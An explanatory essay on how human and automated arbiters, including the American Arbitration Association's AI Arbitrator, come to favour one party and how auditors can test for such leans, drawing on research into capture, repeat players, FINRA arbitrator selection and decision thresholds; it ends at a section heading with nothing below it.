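# How neutral automated decision-makers come to favour one side, and how to audit for it

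## What it means for an arbiter to favour one side

An arbiter is a person, institution or machine that decides between parties and should favour none of them. Examples include judges, arbitrators, an insurer's claims reviewer, the refund desk of an online marketplace and a program that ranks bids for a contract. A party is anyone with a stake in the decision, such as a claimant, respondent, insurer or patient. Legal systems have long dealt with human arbiters who favour one side, and they have developed partial safeguards. A judge who owns shares in a litigant must step aside, and losers can often appeal. Software now makes or drafts some of these decisions. A program has no financial stake in the outcome, but it can still favour a party, and it may do so in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

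A lean is a systematic tendency to decide for one party for reasons that the rules and the merits do not justify. A single odd decision is not a lean, nor is a long run of wins for a party that had the better case each time. Drift is a lean that appears or grows over time. It can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a supplier may replace the model underneath a decision system, and the new model may weigh the same evidence differently. Capture is the process by which a party gains lasting influence over an arbiter or the body that runs it. Capture often produces a lean, but many leans have other causes.

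Automated arbiters come in three kinds, and each can come to favour one side in a different way. The simplest applies fixed rules, such as a program that pays every passenger whose flight arrives more than three hours late. Anyone can read the rule, so any lean must come from the details of how it is applied. If the programmer measures arrival by touchdown and the law measures it by the opening of the doors, the airline pays less often than it should. The second kind is a statistical model trained on thousands of past decisions, which engineers adjust until its outputs match the recorded outcomes. Nobody writes the rule down, and the model picks up whatever patterns the old decisions contain, whether or not the law supports them. The newest kind is the language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that reads and writes language. It can take in both sides' arguments and produce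 a reasoned decision, and its tendencies may come from its original training text, later tuning or its operator's instructions.

### The AI Arbitrator

One working system combines all three. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit body that administers arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties agree to let a neutral outsider decide their dispute, usually with binding force. On 3 November 2025 it opened a service called the AI Arbitrator, at first only for construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The service now also covers commercial disputes, still with two parties and documents only (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitrator*). It handles only claims for money, and binding arbitration is not available in California (AAA, *Release Notes*, July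 2026).

The procedure follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). A claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If the respondent does not agree, the AI Arbitrator is not used, and a case already covered by an AAA arbitration clause goes to traditional arbitration. If the respondent agrees, the two sides file in turn, with ten business days for each round. They may submit written argument, exhibits and legal authorities, and only these submissions count. The AI Arbitrator summarises each side's claims, evidence and law, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.

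The parties then see nothing until the end. The system lists the key issues for a human arbitrator to review and edit, then analyses each one. The arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and the system drafts an award with brief reasons. The award may cover damages, attorney's fees and the split of costs. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. Afterwards, the arbitrator can correct clerical or arithmetical errors but cannot reopen the decision.

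So a contractor can catch a summary that misreads its invoice. It cannot catch a draft that reads the invoice correctly and then gives it too little weight, because the AAA shows the parties neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award. Only the human arbitrator is in a position to notice. (The AI Arbitrator also picks that person from the AAA's roster, though a party that objects on grounds of bias gets a replacement.)

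The system seems to be more than a clerk, although the AAA insists publicly that it does not decide cases on its own. Under the rules, both parties consent to its making a "preliminary decision". Diana Didia, the AAA's chief information and innovation officer, is franker in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, a March 2026 interview. She contrasts tools that only summarise documents with the AI Arbitrator, which analyses the law and proposes outcomes. The proposal matters most for studying whether the system favours one side, because the human starts from it.

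How much protection the human gives is disputed. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that the check works only if arbitrators study the case itself and do not simply follow the system's output. It doubts that they can do this and keep the time savings that are the product's selling point, which the AAA puts at 20 to 25 per cent. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points to automation bias, the tendency of people who review a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it is wrong. Both concerns are plausible, but neither is based on records of what AAA arbitrators do with the system's drafts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that the system had not yet issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use.

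A lean can enter the system at several points in its training. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA and its partner QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples and comments from construction lawyers and arbitrators. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a reposted summary of a Verge article, identifies the underlying language models as OpenAI's. Didia also mentions carefully engineered prompts and retrieval, a technique in which software fetches relevant passages from a chosen collection and gives them to the model. Quinn Emanuel describes a standardised rulebook alongside the historical decisions. Gorer worries that if the arbitrators who wrote the past awards regularly favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, the system may reproduce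 that preference in its drafts.

Changes to a system bring a further risk, which the AAA acknowledges. Didia says that operators must revalidate a system when its underlying model is upgraded, and that many organisations cannot even tell which models their tools run on. The AAA monitors its own system for degradation and, according to Akin Gump, says it has detected and corrected biases. That statement is hard to assess without knowing what would count as a bias towards a party, which is not obvious.

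### Errors, open rules and one-sided caseloads

An arbiter's mistake always hurts somebody, but a single mistake, even a grave one, is not evidence that the arbiter favours one side. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* recounts *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which the Québec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award because a generative AI tool had made up the authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning. Invented precedents can hurt either side, and one case can't show whether an arbitrator's mistakes tend to hurt the same side.

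Random error can look like favour. Suppose party A deserves to win 800 of 1,000 disputes, and the arbiter gets one in ten wrong, whichever side deserves to win. A loses 80 disputes it should have won and wins 20 it should have lost, so it wins 740 in total. Its opponents gain 60 wins on balance, and A may well suspect the arbiter of siding with them. But the error rate was the same for both sides, and A lost more because it had more good cases to lose.

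Some rules openly favour one side. In most civil disputes the claimant bears the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The AAA's rules contain a smaller asymmetry of this type. If a claimant fails to file its main submission and there is no counterclaim, the AAA closes the case, but if the respondent does not respond, the case goes ahead. An arbiter that applies such a rule faithfully does not lean, and critics who may think the rule unfair disagree with whoever wrote it. An arbiter leans when it departs from the rule, for example by demanding near certainty from one company's opponents when the law requires them only to show that their account is more likely than not.

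Caseloads can be lopsided too. A water company that sues only over unpaid bills, and has meter readings to support every claim, will win nearly all its cases even if the judge is completely fair.

### Why a win rate proves little

The obvious way to look for a lean is to count victories. Take two arbiters, each with 1,000 disputes between party A and various opponents:

| | Impartial arbiter | Leaning arbiter |
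|---|---|---|
| Disputes A deserves to win | 800 | 600 |
| A's wins among those | 800 | 600 |
| Disputes the opponent deserves to win | 200 | 400 |
| A's wins among those | 0 | 200 |
| A's win rate | 80% | 80% |

The win rates are identical, but the impartial arbiter made no mistakes, while the leaning arbiter made 200, all in A's favour, and denied A's opponents half the wins they had earned. Anyone who knew which side deserved to win each dispute would see the difference. A record of outcomes does not contain that information, and in a real dispute the merits are what the parties disagree about.

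*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) describes a deeper problem with win rates. Parties settle most disputes before a decision, and the disputes that remain are not a random sample.

Their model starts from what each side expects. Let *J* be the sum at stake, *P*<sub>c</sub> the claimant's own estimate of its chance of winning, and *P*<sub>r</sub> the respondent's estimate of that same chance. Going to a decision costs them *C*<sub>c</sub> and *C*<sub>r</sub>. Leaving aside the cost of negotiating, the claimant will accept any offer above *P*<sub>c</sub>*J* − *C*<sub>c</sub>, and the respondent will pay anything up to *P*<sub>r</sub>*J* + *C*<sub>r</sub>. No deal is possible when the claimant's minimum exceeds the respondent's maximum, that is, when

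(*P*<sub>c</sub> − *P*<sub>r</sub>)*J* > *C*<sub>c</sub> + *C*<sub>r</sub>.

Suppose the claim is for $100,000 and a decision would cost each side $15,000. If the claimant puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and the respondent puts the claimant's chance at 60 per cent, the claimant will accept as little as $55,000 and the respondent will pay up to $75,000, so they settle. If the estimates are 80 and 40 per cent, the claimant wants at least $65,000 and the respondent will pay no more than $55,000, so the case goes to the arbiter.

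Estimates rarely differ that much unless the case lies close to the line between winning and losing, where a small misjudgement turns an expected victory into an expected defeat. Decided disputes therefore cluster around the line. Priest and Klein showed that, when both sides have the same amount at stake, the claimants' win rate approaches 50 per cent as the parties' estimates become more accurate, wherever the line is. This result does not hold when the stakes are unequal. An insurer that has used the same clause in thousands of policies risks far more than one payout if it loses, so it will settle its weak cases and fight the strong ones. Its win rate will then rise above 50 per cent even if the arbiter is perfectly impartial.

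An arbiter can also favour A without this showing clearly in A's win rate. Suppose it starts to require less proof from A, and everyone who deals with A finds out. Opponents who would once have fought now settle on worse terms. The disputes that still reach a decision are mostly close calls under the new standard, so A's win rate moves back towards its earlier level. The harm to A's opponents is now in their settlements, which do not appear in a record of decisions.

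*Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, 2014) argued that selection effects are only partial, so a change in the win rate can still provide information about a change in the standard. A sudden jump is worth investigating, particularly if it comes before the parties have had time to adjust. The level of a win rate alone is evidence of very little.

Two more filters affect which cases reach an award from the AI Arbitrator. Both parties have to opt in, so a party that expects to do badly before a machine can decline. The rules also let the parties agree to pause the case for 30 days or longer at any time before the award, and the AAA encourages them to try mediation. If contractors won 70 per cent of the AI Arbitrator's awards, nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the system favoured contractors.

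### Exchanging the parties

A better definition compares the arbiter's own decisions when the parties trade places. Each dispute has a claimant and a respondent, each with its own facts and arguments. An arbiter leans if swapping which party fills which role, with the facts, arguments and law held fixed, changes its decisions in a consistent direction.

In symbols, let *W*(*d*; A, B) equal 1 if the claimant wins dispute *d* when A is the claimant and B the respondent, and 0 if the claimant loses. The arbiter leans towards A over B if the average of

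*W*(*d*; A, B) − *W*(*d*; B, A)

over many disputes is above zero. For a single dispute the difference is +1 if A wins from both seats, −1 if B wins from both, and 0 if the same seat wins whoever occupies it.

We can apply this to the two arbiters in the table by treating A's opponents as a single party, B. With the impartial arbiter, A deserves to win 200 disputes after the exchange and wins exactly those. Every decision follows the seat, so the average is zero. Suppose the leaning arbiter treats A the same way in either seat, granting it every dispute it deserves to win and half of those it does not. After the exchange, A deserves to win 400 disputes and wins them all, plus 300 of the other 600. Across the two rounds, A wins 500 of the 1,000 disputes from both seats and B wins none from both, so the average is +0.5.

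The definition requires a consistent direction in order to exclude random error. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some decisions will flip after the names are exchanged even if names play no part. If ten flips favour A and ten favour B, they cancel out. Paired statistical tests determine how many flips in one direction are needed to rule out chance. An open rule, such as the burden of proof, does not count as favouring a side, because it applies to whoever is the claimant. Nor does a one-sided caseload, because the definition compares each dispute only with the same dispute after the names are exchanged.

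Holding the facts fixed takes some judgement. A company's name is normally irrelevant, but its conduct under earlier contracts may be proper evidence, and a law may set a higher standard for a professional builder than for a homeowner. The result of exchanging the parties is meaningful only if someone has first decided which features belong to the party and which to the case.

The definition also misses favouritism towards a role, such as insurer or contractor. One insurer can be swapped for another, but swapping an insurer with a patient creates a different case, because the patient has the illness and the insurer wrote the policy. An arbiter that turned down half of all valid claims against every insurer would therefore pass the test, since replacing one insurer's name with another's would not change its decisions. The AI Arbitrator would also pass if its 1,500 construction awards happened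 to be too generous to contractors, because swapping the names of two building firms would not reveal this, and a contractor cannot become the property owner without a new set of facts. To find a lean towards a role, an auditor needs some independent measure of who deserved to win.

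## How parties capture the people and bodies that decide

Parties who share a role, such as insurers or brokerage firms, can cause a decision-maker to favour that role. Economists and political scientists first studied capture in regulators, the public agencies that set prices and safety rules for an industry. A regulator acts as an arbiter when it decides between companies and their customers, for example by setting the price of electricity.

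### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

For most of the twentieth century, economists saw regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrected market failures. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to doubt this after he and Claire Friedland studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that regulation persists even when it fails at its stated purpose because it serves the industry, which has the motive and the means to steer it.

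The economist Sam Peltzman explains the reasoning in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). A commission might be considering a price rise that would take $5 a year from each of two million households and give the $10 million to ten companies. A household that spent a day studying the proposal would lose more in time than it could save, so most households sensibly remain ignorant. Each company would gain $1 million a year and can afford to become an expert. The companies are also easier to organise, because ten firms can share the cost of a campaign and notice if one doesn't pay. They can then lobby, give money to politicians and offer officials jobs later. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

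Peltzman thinks this goes too far in one respect, because industries often fight new regulation, as they fought the labour reforms of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s, and gain influence over the agency only once it exists. Later economists also replaced Stigler's model of a single dominant industry with one in which several organised groups compete.

Capture is not always permanent. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in American trucking and rail freight. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain barely lobbied. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, warned the committee that most House members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the reform failed. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was high and the government was paying for bankrupt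 railroads. He asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within five years every item on the committee's agenda had become law.

### Information, jobs and a shared outlook

A party can also gain influence, without bribery, through an arbiter's need for information. The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), quotes an observer of a court where creditors regularly applied to take debtors' wages. To even out the work, the clerk scheduled one or two of the most frequent applicants each day, and over several months he got to know them. He tended to believe the creditor's version because he knew the creditor and not the debtor, though the observer saw no other favouritism. At the US Supreme Court, justices or their clerks reportedly turned to the government's brief when they wanted the key issues in a complicated case quickly, because the government's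 lawyers had a record of competent work. This gave the government a better chance of framing the question.

The prospect of a future job can also influence officials. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions a commissioner at the US telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions. Just over a year later, she left to become a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. An official who hopes for such a job may avoid annoying the companies that could offer it, even if none has made an offer.

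The hardest channel to pin down is a shared outlook, which scholars call cultural or cognitive capture. David Freeman Engstrom's *Corralling Capture* (2013) gives the example of American financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis. On this account, banks persuaded regulators that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country, and the regulators loosened the rules because they believed it. Engstrom is sceptical of the concept, arguing that if capture includes persuasion, it starts to look like the ordinary contest of ideas.

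In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted this prediction ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. But as Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter only records what one interested observer expected to happen, and doesn't establish what the commission did.

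### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter standard. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
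- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The requirement of intent separates capture from cases where an industry benefits by coincidence, through an official's mistake or as a by-product of good regulation. Stigler had recommended inferring a law's purpose from who wins and loses, but the economist Roger Noll saw a danger of circularity. Almost any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of limits on cotton dust in American factories. Large firms stopped opposing the limits once they had paid to comply, and one economist inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. That may be true, but the rule could also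 have lasted through inertia, because American law is hard to change or because the public supported it.

This standard will miss some real capture, since parties rarely write down their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are more common. They have doubts about the industry's role even in the case they consider closest to proven, that of the board that once controlled entry to American air routes.

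They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but does not cancel them. They suspect that weak capture is common, and they criticise writers who find some industry influence and immediately recommend abolishing the agency.

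Many people use the word "capture" more loosely, for almost any decision they dislike. Engstrom calls capture a "much-abused" idea and notes that nearly any policy can be presented as serving the public, so the accusation is easy to make and hard to refute. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, notes that most claims of capture lack a rigorous causal argument. These criticisms are a good reason to demand evidence, but they don't show that capture doesn't happen.

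Part of the standard should be easier to meet for arbiters than for regulators. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the legislature's intent as a benchmark for the public interest. An investigator can usually compare an arbiter's decisions with something more specific, such as an insurance policy or a contract. The last part of the standard remains difficult to meet, because an auditor who swaps the parties' names can find a lean without learning who caused it. If nobody caused it, the lean is not capture.

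According to Engstrom, studies offer little solid support for the classic theory of regulatory capture, despite its popularity, and dispersed groups such as consumers and environmentalists often win. He suggests that scholars may have focused on the wrong decisions. When an American agency writes a general rule, it must notify the public and invite comments, so opponents can object. Individual rulings and decisions not to prosecute attract far less attention. For example, the US Department of Justice regularly decides whether to join lawsuits that private whistleblowers bring against firms accused of defrauding the government. Until Engstrom built the first large dataset of these suits, even Congress had no overall picture of the department's choices. He would worry more about capture where an official decides one case at a time, usually for one side or the other.

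### Why repeat players come out ahead

Galanter explained how some parties can do better in individual cases without capturing anyone. A repeat player, such as an insurer, a prosecutor or a finance company, appears before the same arbiters many times and can learn from it. It typically faces someone he called a one-shotter, such as an accident victim or a spouse in a divorce. A repeat player must also have little at stake in any single case and enough resources to pursue its long-term interests, so Galanter's definition excludes the penniless alcoholic who keeps appearing in criminal court.

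He listed several advantages. A repeat player can prepare for a dispute before it happens, because it writes the standard contract and keeps the records. It has specialists and low start-up costs for each new case. It gets to know the court's staff. It has a reputation to protect, so opponents believe its threats to fight. It can risk losing some cases to gain more overall, lobby for better rules and choose its cases so that the courts develop rules in its favour. It can also spend money to make sure favourable rules take effect in practice.

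A party with many similar claims can save money by settling with people who can't risk losing, even when no judge does anything wrong. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000 from an insurer. A driver who can't afford to leave with nothing may settle for $35,000. The insurer has hundreds of such claims, so it can treat each as a cost of $50,000 on average. Settling this one saves it $15,000 before counting legal fees.

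A repeat player can influence the law by settling cases that might produce an unfavourable precedent and appealing those that might produce a favourable one. A one-shotter has little reason to care about the precedent and just wants to win the current case. In the figures Galanter cites, the US government's lawyers took only about one in ten of their appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought. Over many years, precedents should come to favour parties that select their cases this way.

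Most of these advantages do not require the arbiter to be biased. An arbiter that faithfully applies a rule the insurer lobbied for, to a contract the insurer wrote, may be impartial between the parties in front of it. Familiarity with court staff is the exception, because it can affect whom the staff believe. One-shotters sometimes have an advantage too, because they will never meet the opponent again and can fight hard without fear of reprisals.

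Court outcomes fit the theory but do not prove it. In *Afterword* (1975), Galanter reported outcomes in civil courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Organisations (businesses and government bodies) won completely in 65 per cent of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals won completely in 20 per cent of the cases they brought against organisations. Organisations also did better in nearly every common category of case, so the mix of categories cannot fully explain the gap. But they may have chosen stronger cases within each category, and Galanter acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that repeat players' advantages caused the gap.

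### How firms get friendlier arbitrators

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) provides stronger evidence because its data show who could have decided each case as well as who did. It covers about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Virtually all US brokerage contracts require customers to arbitrate instead of suing, and one body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), runs the arbitrations. The median claim was for $240,000, and arbitrators awarded 53 per cent of the amount claimed on average.

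FINRA keeps a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators, many of them current or former financial advisers. Large claims go to a panel of three. For each seat on a panel, a computer draws a separate random list of names, usually ten. Since 2007, each side has been able to strike up to four names from a list of ten. Each side then ranks the remaining names, and FINRA appoints the arbitrator with the best combined rank. Arbitrators earn $300 or more per hearing, but they are paid only if they are appointed to a panel.

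The researchers first tested whether awards depend on who the arbitrator is. They compared awards in similar cases, allowing for the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim, the adviser's record, the place and the year. Adding the arbitrator's identity to their statistical model raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19 to 55 per cent. Some of that increase is an artefact, because adding thousands of variables improves the fit of any model. The figure still reached 37 per cent when the researchers assigned arbitrators to cases at random in the data. After correcting for this, they estimated that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awards 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

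They then looked at which arbitrators were appointed in 536 cases for which they had the full lists FINRA had sent to the parties. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to be appointed than those on the same lists who gave above-average awards. A random draw gives both groups the same chance of appearing on a list, so the difference must arise after the draw.

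Egan and colleagues favour the explanation that firms know more about the arbitrators they are choosing between. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers arbitrate once, though FINRA sends customers the case numbers of each arbitrator's past awards, so a determined customer could in principle repeat the researchers' analysis. Compared with unrepresented customers, those whose lawyers specialised in these disputes got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. A rule change provides better evidence. Before 2007 the parties could strike as many names as they liked. When FINRA limited them to four strikes, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

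Suppose, for example, that the ten arbitrators would award 35, 40, 45 and so on up to 80 per cent of the claim, an average of 57.5 per cent. The firm strikes the four most generous, who would award 65 per cent or more. If the customer strikes four of the other six at random, and the arbitrator is drawn at random from the two left, the expected award is 47.5 per cent. If she knows the arbitrators as well as the firm does, she strikes the four least generous, leaving those who would award 55 and 60 per cent, and the expected award returns to 57.5 per cent.

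### When arbitrators compete for appointments

That example treats the roster as fixed, but arbitrators can see which colleagues get work and adjust their awards. Comparing arbitrators cannot reveal this, because if every arbitrator becomes stingier by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. Egan and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model of the arbitrator's choice.

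In the model, each arbitrator believes that some share *b* of the claim is a fair award, and chooses the share *a* that she will actually give. Firms can predict *a*, and customers cannot. Let Γ(*a*) be her chance of getting the appointment, *fee* her pay for a case, and θ the weight she puts on fairness. Her expected payoff is

Γ(*a*) × (*fee* − θ|*a* − *b*|).

Because firms strike the most generous arbitrators, Γ(*a*) falls as *a* rises. She therefore never gains by awarding more than she thinks fair, but she may gain by awarding less. Her best choice satisfies

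*b* − *a* = *fee*/θ − Γ(*a*)/|Γ′(*a*)|,

where Γ′(*a*) is the rate at which her chance of appointment changes as she becomes more generous. If the right-hand side is negative, she simply awards *b*. Otherwise she cuts her award, and she cuts it more if the fee is high, if she cares little about fairness, or if a slightly larger award would cost her many appointments. If she cares only about money, there is no limit. Every arbitrator tries to be a little friendlier to the industry than the others, until all of them give the lowest possible award.

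Real arbitrators stop well short of this, and the researchers used the 2007 change to estimate where. Awards rose by roughly 5 points after FINRA limited strikes. The model reproduces that rise when arbitrators are willing to cut an award by one point for every extra $100 they expect to earn. With a typical fee of $1,200, no arbitrator in the model cuts her award by more than 12 points.

The researchers then estimated that if FINRA assigned arbitrators without input from the parties, the average award would rise from 53 to 61 per cent of the claim, or by about $60,000. About 60 per cent of this difference comes from the firms' skill at striking names. The other 40 per cent comes from arbitrators competing to be chosen, which lowers awards across the whole roster. A customer who hires an expert can avoid the first effect but not the second, because arbitrators adapt to the customers they usually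 see. If most customers became well informed, arbitrators would have less reason to please firms, and even uninformed customers would benefit.

Under the same model, the popular reform of paying arbitrators more would hurt customers. Some reformers expect better pay to encourage arbitrators to set aside their biases, but a higher fee makes each appointment more valuable, and arbitrators get appointments by pleasing the side that knows whom to strike. Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling the fee would lower the average award by 6 points, or $45,000, while cutting it by a quarter would raise awards by about one point. Giving each side six strikes instead of four would lower awards by another 6 points, because only the firms would use the extra strikes well. A longer list of arbitrators would help customers, since the firm could remove a smaller proportion of the generous ones.

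Some of these results are more reliable than others. The 50 per cent figure is hard to explain away because it comes from random lists and actual appointments. The $60,000 and the 40 per cent depend on the model, including its estimate of how much arbitrators care about fairness. They also compare awards with what arbitrators would think fair, which may not be what customers deserved. About 40 per cent of the arbitrators in the data had worked in the securities industry, and their sense of fairness could itself favour firms, or occasionally disfavour them. Those whom the industry had fired tended to give higher awards. The industry also worries that arbitrators friendlier to customers would attract frivolous claims. The researchers estimate that a claim with little merit has an expected payoff of $2,150 under the current system, which they consider small given the cost of bringing a case.

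### Why older studies found arbitrators interchangeable

Earlier research was much more reassuring. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues argued in 1992 that parties eliminate any arbitrator known to favour one side, so arbitrators have an incentive to remain "statistically exchangeable", meaning that it should hardly matter which of them decides. Studies of disputes between unions and employers supported this.

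Egan and colleagues reconcile the two findings by what each party knows about the arbitrators. Unions and employers both arbitrate often and know the arbitrators. Each side strikes those who favour the other, so arbitrators at both extremes lose work, and those competing for it move towards the middle. In securities disputes only the firm knows enough to strike accurately, so arbitrators competing for work move towards the firm's side. When customers in the researchers' model knew as much as firms, the average award rose to about 60 per cent and awards became much more predictable.

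Agreement among arbiters is weak evidence of impartiality. In the model's extreme case, where arbitrators care only about money and only firms are informed, all arbitrators favour the industry as much as they can and give the same award.

### Favouring the side that made the appointment

In many international arbitrations, each party appoints one member of the panel. Critics have long suspected these arbitrators of favouring their appointers, but past cases can't easily settle the matter because selection and affiliation can produce the same votes. Selection means that a party chooses someone already sympathetic to its position, who might have voted the same way if the opponent had appointed her. Affiliation means that an arbitrator becomes more favourable to a party because that party appointed her.

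Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to isolate the effect of affiliation. According to Puig's summary, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Wolters Kluwer), they gave practising international arbitrators a short description of an imaginary dispute and asked how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. They told a randomly chosen group that one of the parties had appointed them, and gave the rest a blind appointment, in which the arbitrator does not know who made the choice. Because assignment was random, the two groups had similar prior sympathies on average, so selection could not explain a difference between their answers.

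Among 266 participants, those with a party appointment were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. That is a large effect for a single sentence in an imaginary case. Because no real appointment was at stake, it also suggests that arbitrators can favour an appointer without the financial motive in Egan and colleagues' model. But the question concerned costs, on which arbitrators have wide discretion, and participants answered alone. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain in the main decision, after discussion with two colleagues.

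Puig recommends blind appointments, which should reduce affiliation as long as the arbitrator cannot guess from the arguments which side chose her. They would not reduce selection, because a party can still search for a sympathiser and appoint her without revealing that it did so.

### When one party chooses the machine

An investor in a FINRA dispute can strike some of the proposed arbitrators, but a patient has no say in which software an insurer buys to review claims. The insurer can test several products on its old claims and buy the one that would have paid out least. That would tilt decisions towards the insurer even if every vendor had built its product in good faith. Vendors also have reason to build what insurers prefer, because they want contracts much as arbitrators want appointments. A contract that pays the vendor per denial would strengthen that incentive, and if the insurer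 owns the vendor, they are parts of the same business.

Applying these findings to software vendors is an inference, because Egan and colleagues studied people. They argue that their findings matter wherever parties can influence who decides and the deciders want to be chosen. They point to a theoretical model of American bankruptcy, in which companies file in courts that favour debtors and ambitious judges compete to attract them. Vendors' incentives look similar, but the size of the effect for them is unknown.

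The effect could be larger when the decision-maker is automated. In the model, a race to the bottom is prevented by the discomfort a human arbitrator feels when she makes an award she thinks unfair. An engineer who adjusts a threshold may not feel that discomfort, because he may never read a claimant's file. A vendor can also give each client different settings, whereas an arbitrator has one reputation. But a vendor that sells to both hospitals and insurers would risk losing one group by pleasing the other, and its settings leave records that a court could order it to produce.

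The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator avoids the simplest version of the problem because the association chose the technology and both parties must agree to use it. But the association still needs business, and in consumer disputes the company usually writes the arbitration clause and names the provider. It is an open question whether that affects how any provider designs its software.

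*Who Picks the Arbitrator* (De Palo and Lespérance, 2026) describes a mock hearing about software that helps people choose human arbitrators, which JAMS, a large arbitration provider, organised with the legal research company Jus Mundi. The participants agreed that existing tools can rank arbitrators by past appointments, expertise and other features. Robert Mahari of Stanford, who argued for using the tools, warned that without testing they could reproduce old appointment patterns and present them as neutral. Both organisers have an interest in the market, and the article contains no data. But in the full FINRA sample, arbitrators one standard deviation friendlier to the industry received about 8.5 per cent more cases, so a tool that treated past appointments as a mark of quality would tend to recommend them. These tools could also help customers, if they gave them the knowledge of arbitrators'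 records that firms already have.

Affiliation bias may be easier to prevent in a machine than in a person. An operator can remove any mention of the buyer from a language model's instructions, and auditors can repeat Puig and Strezhnev's experiment by telling the model that one side or the other chose it. Hiding the buyer's name would not help, though, if the buyer had chosen a model that already favoured its side.

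Bias in the software would not be enough to prove that a buyer had captured a vendor. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the useful evidence would be tender documents, requests for changes, and the test results the buyer saw before signing. These could show whether the buyer asked for the bias or knowingly chose software that had it, or whether the bias came from the vendor's training data without anyone noticing. An auditor who depends on the same buyer for work may be reluctant to ask for this evidence.

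## Pay and thresholds that favour one outcome

An insurer can still bias decisions through the vendor's contract after it has chosen the software. If the contract pays the vendor more for a denial than for an approval, the vendor has a reason to deny claims even when its software assesses their merits accurately. This incentive affects the threshold, the degree of doubt at which a reviewer switches from approving claims to denying them.

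### How costs set the threshold

A reviewer can make two errors. A wrongful denial refuses a valid claim, and a wrongful approval grants an invalid one. Let *D* be what a wrongful denial costs the reviewer, *A* what a wrongful approval costs it, and *p* its estimate of the probability that a claim is invalid. If it denies the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. If it approves, its expected cost is *pA*. A reviewer that minimises its own costs therefore denies when (1 − *p*)*D* < *pA*, which rearranges to

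*p* > *t*, where *t* = *D*/(*D* + *A*).

If wrongful denials and wrongful approvals do equal harm, *t* is 0.5, and the reviewer denies only claims that are more likely invalid than valid. But the patient usually bears most of the harm of a wrongful denial, as pain or an unpaid bill. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of *D*, the threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09.

If 100 claims each have a 20 per cent chance of being invalid, the reviewer approves them all at a threshold of 0.5, including about 20 that are invalid. If the threshold is lowered to 0.09, it denies them all, including about 80 that are valid. The predictions are the same in both cases, so an auditor who tested only their accuracy would find nothing wrong.

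The reviewer leans when what it stands to gain or lose moves its threshold away from the one the rules require. It can lean towards claimants too, for example if a hospital pays it for every approval. A threshold other than 0.5 is not in itself a lean, because the rules may require one. Criminal courts deliberately accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, and an insurance policy could require payment unless the insurer is nearly certain that a claim is invalid.

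### Medicare's WISeR pilot

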